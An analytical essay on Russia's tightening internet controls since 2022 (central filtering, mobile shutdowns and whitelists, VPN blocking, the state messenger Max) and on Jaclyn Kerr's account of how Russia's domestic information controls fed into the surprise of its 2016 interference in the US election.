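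Russia could block more by then because it had new equipment. Until 2019 Roskomnadzor sent its blacklist to internet providers, and each blocked the sites in its own way, with uneven results. The "sovereign internet" law of that year required providers to install filtering devices, known as TSPU, which the state controls centrally. When Roskomnadzor blacklisted the website of Human Rights Watch in April 2022, users of many providers lost access at the same moment. The register of blocked sites grew from under 200,000 entries just before the invasion to 1.2 million by 2025, according to Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site.

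Some of the older caution survived for a while. In 2024 the authorities slowed YouTube down without formally banning it, and by February 2025 its traffic had fallen by 80 percent. *The Great Russian Firewall*, a study by the Polish research centre OSW, attributes this soft approach to fear of a public reaction, as one would expect from Kerr's model. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor openly confirmed "gradual restrictions" on Telegram. By June most Russians could not open the app without a workaround such as a VPN, an encrypted connection through another server that hides which sites a person visits.

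Russia's mobile internet shutdowns go well beyond anything in the 2018 report. Observers counted 69 in May 2025 and 655 in June. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Internet Shutdowns Escalate* (2026) describes how the authorities cut mobile internet in parts of Moscow for almost three weeks in March 2026. People could not order taxis or pay by card in many shops. During shutdowns, providers are supposed to keep a "whitelist" of approved services running, such as state portals, banks and Russian social networks. VPNs do not help, because everything outside the list is unreachable. The list had passed 900 services by 12 November 2026, when the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told the CNews Forum that it was close to its technical limit.

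Officials say the shutdowns protect people from Ukrainian drones. This is plausible, since drones can use mobile networks, and Kolomychenko (2025) also treats stopping drones as a motive in *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* But drones do not explain why YouTube was slowed on home computers, or why parliament removed the requirement of a security threat from a February 2026 law that lets the FSB demand shutdowns. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) traces that change through the drafts.

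Some outages are not deliberate shutdowns. The rights group Access Now counts only disruptions it can trace to a deliberate act. D'Ortona and colleagues compare its count with automatic measurements, which record about a hundred times as many disruptions. Both rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. On 23 November 2026, residents of Moscow and St Petersburg reported problems with mobile and home connections. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) described the cause as unknown.

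The government is also moving people to Max, its chosen messaging app. VK, the company behind VKontakte, launched Max in March 2025 on the model of China's WeChat, which combines messages, payments and public services. The pressure on Durov in 2014 had left the state with a compliant company to build the app. Since September 2025, Max has come preinstalled on every phone sold in Russia, and schools have had to use it to contact families. By February 2026 it had 77.5 million monthly users, against 95.7 million for Telegram, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). Compulsion explains much of Max's figure. In a 2025 survey that OSW cites, fewer than 6 million people read channels on Max.

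### The "digital dilemma" revisited

Kerr returned to the dictator's dilemma in her 2023 essay *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, where she criticizes the model less than in her 2018 article. She still thinks it oversimplifies, but uses it to explain why restrictions increased in so many countries. After the protests of the early 2010s, rulers who had seen the internet as a source of growth began to see it as a threat to their survival. Censorship equipment also became cheaper, and democracies agreed less about internet freedom, so rulers had less to lose by breaking the norm.

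The war fits this reasoning, because sanctions and the departure of foreign companies had already taken away much of the investment and goodwill that restraint was supposed to protect, while the government had more to hide. But restrictions still do damage. By some estimates the Moscow shutdown cost businesses a billion roubles a day, and CNews reported that mobile traffic fell by 40 percent in some regions in the first half of 2026. Zavadskaya describes a "control trap", in which restrictions damage the network, people find ways round them, and officials respond with more restrictions. She thinks the shutdowns, along with inflation and taxes, contributed to a fall in Putin's approval rating that spring.

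### Has Russia moved towards the Chinese model?

Kerr asked in 2018 whether the two systems would converge and left the question open. Russia's system has since moved much closer to China's, a conclusion D'Ortona and colleagues share. Like China, Russia now blocks the main foreign platforms, filters traffic centrally and pushes users towards domestic substitutes. The ballot-box video would be hard to find in Russia today without a VPN, and impossible to load on a phone during a whitelist shutdown.

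China restricted foreign platforms before most of its people depended on them, and had strong domestic companies to replace them. Russia is doing this late and with difficulty, since its internet developed as a collection of separate networks and its users are already used to foreign platforms. In March 2025, 36 percent of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they used a VPN. Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026 and aims to block 92 percent of VPN traffic by 2030, but heavy spending has not defeated VPNs, according to analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The filters sometimes fail under load, and the government plans to replace them.

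Russia has gone further than China in one respect, by using whitelists that block everything officials have not approved, whereas the Great Firewall blocks what is forbidden. So far Russia has used whitelists in selected regions and mostly on mobile networks, though OSW also reports shutdowns of fixed connections. Some shutdowns are open-ended, such as one announced in November 2025 for parts of Ulyanovsk region, which is due to last until the war is over. Officials still present shutdowns as a wartime safety measure, but a senior member of parliament called them a "new norm" in March 2026.

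### Kerr's forecast about AI

In 2018, Kerr considered whether artificial intelligence would let Russia censor everything it had failed to censor before. She thought that, as long as limited censorship kept working, Russia was more likely to use the technology for precise targeting, emotional manipulation and more believable propaganda, at home and abroad.

That condition was not met, and much of the documented domestic use of AI since then has been for censorship. Roskomnadzor's plan for 2026 budgeted 2.27 billion roubles (about $25 million) for a machine-learning system to find and block VPN traffic, according to documents that Forbes Russia saw and CyberInsider summarised. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* notes that a body under the regulator had already confirmed using AI against VPNs. OSW adds that Roskomnadzor increasingly uses AI to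 search posts for banned topics.

Evidence of AI persuasion at home is thinner. OSW cites a media report that a neural network in Max is meant to influence users' political views, and others that Roskomnadzor is training staff to profile people psychologically and manipulate their emotions. These come close to what Kerr had in mind, but they are isolated reports, and the Roskomnadzor training does not depend on AI. Kerr was closer to right about persuasion abroad. In May 2024, OpenAI said that two Russian operations had used its models to write political comments and articles for foreign audiences. The record probably understates persuasion, because covert campaigns don't appear in budgets the way filters do.

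Blocking can also interfere with persuasion, because propaganda needs platforms that people use. OSW reported that in March 2026, Russian propaganda officials feared the restrictions would cut off effective channels to the public before September's parliamentary elections.

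## Why does Kerr say the two concepts led to surprise in 2016?

In her chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability* (edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets, 2023), Kerr argues that the Russian government partly developed its methods against its own opposition before using them against the United States, and that American officials were unprepared because their concept of cyberspace left out content. She calls the underlying problem "domain concept misalignment", meaning that rival states use similar words for cyberspace but disagree about what counts as a threat or an attack in it.

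As part of the interference in the 2016 presidential election, Russian military intelligence officers broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee and the email account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. The stolen messages then appeared on WikiLeaks and other sites. Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media, took both sides of divisive arguments and organised real rallies. American officials' concept of cybersecurity covered the theft but not the publication or the fake accounts.

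### From fear of protest to interference abroad

Kerr's explanation starts with Russian strategists, who saw American support for civil society groups, American internet freedom policy, the colour revolutions in neighbouring countries, the Arab Spring and the Moscow demonstrations of 2011–2012 as parts of one hostile effort. The Russian government responded by finding ways to control online discussion at home, and Kerr writes that some of these methods were also useful for attack.

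A website blacklist is no use against a foreign country, but a team that can disrupt discussions among Russians can also disrupt them among Americans if its members write good enough English. Wilde and Sherman (2023) write in *No Water's Edge*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that Putin's associate Yevgeny Prigozhin was financing the Internet Research Agency by 2013 to undermine opposition bloggers in Russia. The agency later turned abroad, to Ukraine, NATO and the United States. Kerr also points to information operations during Russia's conflicts with Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, so the methods were not new in 2016.

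Kerr describes the sequence as a slow security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Moscow thought it was responding to American aggression, and years later Washington thought it was responding to an unprovoked Russian attack.

### One event in two capitals

Strategists usually call escalation vertical when a conflict becomes more intense, and horizontal when it spreads to new places or targets. Kerr adds "diagonal escalation", in which an action falls within one side's idea of the military domain but outside the other's. The two sides then disagree about whether anyone has escalated.

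Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 is a good example, although Kerr does not analyse it in these terms. After observers reported fraud, Clinton, then secretary of state, called for a full investigation. To officials in Washington, this was a routine diplomatic statement about democracy, and military planners had no reason to follow it. Wilde and Sherman recount that Putin said Clinton had given opposition activists "a signal" and that hundreds of millions of dollars were going into their work. By his account, a foreign government had used information to cause unrest around an election. If Russian leaders believed this, they could see interfering in an American election five years later as a reply in kind, though most Americans would not have known there was anything to reply to.

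Kerr points out that such a reply surprises its target in two ways. The target does not expect retaliation, because it does not know that it has done anything hostile. It also does not expect the retaliation to take place in an area it had thought of as civilian. The original offence may not even have come from a government. Kerr notes that charities, companies and media outlets can all appear to be acting for their home countries.

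### The evidence for the surprise

Kerr's best-known evidence comes from General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff. In a January 2013 speech that he also published as an article, he said states were combining "political, economic, informational, humanitarian, and other non-military measures" with a population's protest potential. He put the ratio of non-military to military measures at four to one. After 2016 many Western commentators read this as Russia's plan for attacking the West and called it the "Gerasimov Doctrine". Mark Galeotti, the British specialist on Russia who coined the phrase, publicly apologised for it in 2018.

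Kerr objects that Gerasimov was describing what he thought the United States was already doing. She is right about how he framed the article, but as she notes in her 2018 report, he also urged Russia to use such combined methods and to exploit the weaknesses of stronger opponents. So his article supports her claim that Moscow felt threatened, but it does not show that Russia's aims were only defensive.

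Gerasimov held to this view of the United States. According to Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*, he later accused Washington of a "trojan horse" strategy that used information warfare to mobilise protesters and combined this with precision strikes. Western readers kept looking for doctrines in his speeches. Fridman (2019) describes a new wave of interpretation after his March 2019 speech, including a claim that he had unveiled a "strategy of limited actions".

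On the American side, Kerr cites a 2015 report on strategic surprise by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. She says the report called for better preparation against surprise cyber attacks but considered only critical infrastructure and attacks with physical effects, and did not mention online information or psychological operations. The omission is more striking because the board looked well beyond cyberspace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise* says the board wanted urgent improvements in counterintelligence, and Aviation Week's *DOD Gets Strategic Surprise Threats Warning* lists missile defence and undersea warfare among its concerns. However, a single advisory report cannot show what everyone in the government knew.

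Kerr thinks some American officials understood Russia's view, but they were in the wrong offices. The diplomats who opposed the codes of conduct at the UN knew that Russia considered content a security threat, but the Pentagon's cyber planners worked separately from them. Universities, foundations and think tanks had also treated cybersecurity and internet freedom as separate subjects. As a result, she writes, nobody gave enough thought to the question "what if they take this stuff seriously?"

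Martin Libicki, an American specialist on cyber conflict, recalls that a broad idea of information warfare became prominent in the 1990s and then "left with a whimper". Americans had thus once had a wider concept and dropped it, which fits Kerr's explanation that the surprise in 2016 came more from institutions and habits than from a lack of imagination.

Part of the failure in 2016 was simply poor cybersecurity in the ordinary American sense. The FBI first warned the Democratic National Committee about an intrusion in September 2015, and the committee was slow to act. Kerr's theory is more useful for explaining why so few people asked what the hackers might do with the emails.

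### Do Russian leaders believe in the threat?

A security dilemma requires both sides to act largely out of fear. If Russian leaders invent foreign plots to discredit protesters, Kerr's account is much weaker, because the United States would have been dealing with a hostile government rather than a misunderstanding.

There is some evidence of invention. Lin (2018), in *Developing Responses to Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Influence Operations*, describes the case of David Satter, an American journalist and Kremlin critic. Hackers stole his emails in October 2016 and published them with false passages suggesting that Russian anti-corruption campaigners were taking foreign money. Russian state media presented the emails as proof of a CIA-backed plot to start a colour revolution. Whoever forged the passages knew this evidence was false, but may still have believed there was a foreign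 plot.

Wilde and Sherman's history contains better evidence that officials believed the threat was real. In the mid-1970s the KGB suspected the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn of running subversion from Zurich, and mounted at least twenty operations to discredit him and infiltrate his circle. The Soviet government could easily have denounced him in the newspapers, so secret operations on that scale make more sense if the officers thought he was dangerous.

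Wilde and Sherman accept that talk of foreign threats is useful to the Kremlin. They cite the American diplomat George Kennan, who argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders needed a menace abroad to justify dictatorship at home. They allow that some Russian officials may be posturing, but conclude that Moscow's insecurities are "genuine and deeply entrenched" in Putin's inner circle. Because these fears are also useful, they are probably harder to give up.

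Kerr does not discuss at length whether the Kremlin was sincere. The closest she comes is to argue that governments often lose legitimacy when they repress people openly, so repression indicates what they really fear. This is a good reason to think the Kremlin feared protest, but a weaker one to think it believed Americans were behind the protests, because a government might suppress a movement it knew to be home-grown just as harshly.

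Wilde and Sherman's account also gives Washington less influence over events. They see Russian information warfare mainly as a way of protecting the regime at home. In their view, Russia interfered in the 2016 and 2020 elections as much to discredit Ukraine's 2014 revolution and its American supporters as for reasons specific to the United States. If so, even far more careful American diplomacy might not have prevented the spiral, because Washington did not control whether Ukrainians protested.

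American and Russian interests also conflicted, because the United States wanted to weaken censorship that the Russian government considered necessary for its security. Better understanding might have helped American officials predict Russia's response, but it would not have removed the conflict.

### A theory built on one case

Kerr presents 2016 as an example of a general problem, but it is the only case she examines in detail. She anticipates the objection that the case is unique, but sees "no reason to assume" that it is. Almost every part of social and economic life now involves digital networks, each part has its own laws and experts, and governments differ in what they fear most. She therefore expects similar surprises elsewhere, and mentions cryptocurrency markets, digital supply chains and artificial intelligence as areas where friction might develop.

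This makes further cases plausible, but it does not let us predict which country will misread which action. It is also easy to explain a surprise afterwards by saying the action fell outside the victim's concepts. A stronger test would compare countries with broad and narrow concepts of security before an attack. Ukraine is a discouraging example. Its 2009 doctrine already treated harmful information as a security matter, yet Russian information operations still did damage there in 2014. Kerr could reply that Ukrainians were at least less surprised, but they were still not well defended.

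### Why democracies may be easier targets

Before writing the chapter, Kerr worked on the problem with Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford. In *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, Lin and Kerr (2017) define information warfare and influence operations as the deliberate use of information against an adversary to confuse or mislead it, and perhaps to influence its decisions. They consider this hostile, but not war in the legal sense. The internet makes such operations cheap, fast and largely anonymous, and lets anyone publish across borders. In the handbook version of the paper, they link the appeal of these operations to American military strength, which leads rivals to look for weaknesses elsewhere.

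They argue that liberal democracies are "particularly vulnerable" to these operations and not especially good at conducting them. This reverses a Cold War assumption that democracies can cope better with foreign information because they have less to fear from open debate. Kerr also questions that assumption in her 2018 report.

Lin writes that he and Kerr trace human vulnerability to the mental shortcuts and emotional biases that distort everyone's judgement. Russians and Americans share these biases, so the biases cannot explain why democracies would be more vulnerable. The difference has to come from open media and from legal limits on what a government may do about speech. Yet Kerr also describes authoritarian and hybrid governments as terrified of the same open internet. Perhaps each system has its own weakness, with autocrats fearing that people will organise and democratic leaders fearing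 that voters will lose any shared idea of the facts. The claim also concerns exposure to attack more than its results, and nobody has shown that the 2016 operation changed the outcome of the election.

Lin and Kerr found no good large-scale solution for a free society. A year later, Lin called the shortage of remedies the weakest part of their paper. He suggested research into how to detect campaigns, warn people about false claims before they encounter them, and make political advertising more transparent. His suggestions also included American information operations against adversaries as a defensive response.

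### The danger of copying the attacker

Kerr has doubts about this last option. In her chapter she warns that after a surprise, a government tends to respond in two ways without thinking them through. In "domain concept stretching", it widens its idea of the military domain to include the new threat. In "strategic emulation", it copies the attacker's methods.

Kerr accepts that democracies need to adapt to some extent, but she thinks copying the attacker's methods often helps the attacker. Laws and public expectations make democracies worse at manipulation. When they try it anyway, they make the attacker's behaviour seem more legitimate and give other governments less reason to hold back. Treating public debate as a military matter can also damage that debate at home, for example if officials press platforms to remove posts and the platforms delete too much.

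American policy since 2016 includes examples of both responses. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy listed Russian efforts to influence elections as a threat, and on election day that November, US Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency. Kerr observes that a few years earlier, the agency's work would not have counted as a cyberspace matter. The operation was concept stretching without much emulation, since American operators disrupted a propaganda organisation but did not spread propaganda themselves. In 2020, however, the US military began a secret social media campaign to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, which Reuters exposed in 2024. The campaign was close to what Kerr had feared, and Filipinos who believed the posts might have gone without a vaccine.

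### The case for constant pressure

Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, draws a different lesson in another chapter of the same book. She led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 strategy, so she is defending a policy she helped create. The strategy's main idea, "persistent engagement", is that American forces should act against hostile operations continuously and abroad, rather than wait to punish a serious attack.

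Goldman argues that states learn what is acceptable from what others let them do. Russia and China made theft, interference and manipulation normal because liberal states did not resist early or steadily enough. Each operation was too small to provoke a strong response, but the gains added up. She considers restraint destabilising because it "emboldens aggressors". She adds that competition in cyberspace has not yet escalated into armed conflict.

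Goldman and Kerr agree that authoritarian governments see the free flow of information as a threat to their survival, and both want diplomats and military officers to work together. But Goldman expects pressure to teach such governments where the limits are, while Kerr warns that relying too much on constant operations could militarise public debate, cause escalation and draw more states into information warfare. Kerr's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no strategy can prevent a kind of attack that its planners have not thought of, so persistent engagement would help only against threats that Americans already recognise.

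Events since 2018 do not show whether the pressure reduced Russian campaigns. The campaigns continued, and in September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains that it linked to one of them. Goldman's supporters can argue that there would have been more campaigns without the pressure, but that cannot be tested.

### Kerr's remedies and the closures of 2025

Kerr prefers what she calls asymmetric approaches, together with stronger defences. She does not set out a detailed programme, but for the 2016 attack this could mean protecting campaign email accounts better and warning the public quickly about foreign operations, without creating an American troll farm in response. She wants the officials who negotiate norms and those who plan military operations to work on one strategy, since each group's work affects the other's results. She also wants civilian experts to have a say before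 the military takes on a new area of public life.

Kerr's most original advice is to treat human rights abuses abroad as intelligence. When a government jails bloggers or hires people to drown out critics, it shows what it fears and perhaps what it will consider an attack. Wilde and Sherman likewise suggest that Russia's domestic methods can give early warning of what it will do abroad, and the history of the Internet Research Agency supports them. But this approach could produce many false alarms, because most domestic controls, such as Russia's surveillance system and its mobile internet shutdowns, are difficult to use against a foreign public. Analysts would have to ask whether each new method works without control of the network.

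Since Kerr wrote, the United States has closed several offices that might have done this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025, saying it had helped to censor Americans. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to move the Foreign Malign Influence Center's remaining work to other offices.

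Rubio's reason resembles the old American objection to the Russian and Chinese codes. Kerr had predicted this kind of friction when a democracy expands its idea of security to cover speech. But her remedies also depend on civilian specialists who follow foreign campaigns and can explain them to military planners. The closures eliminated many of their jobs but left Cyber Command's authority to operate abroad in place.
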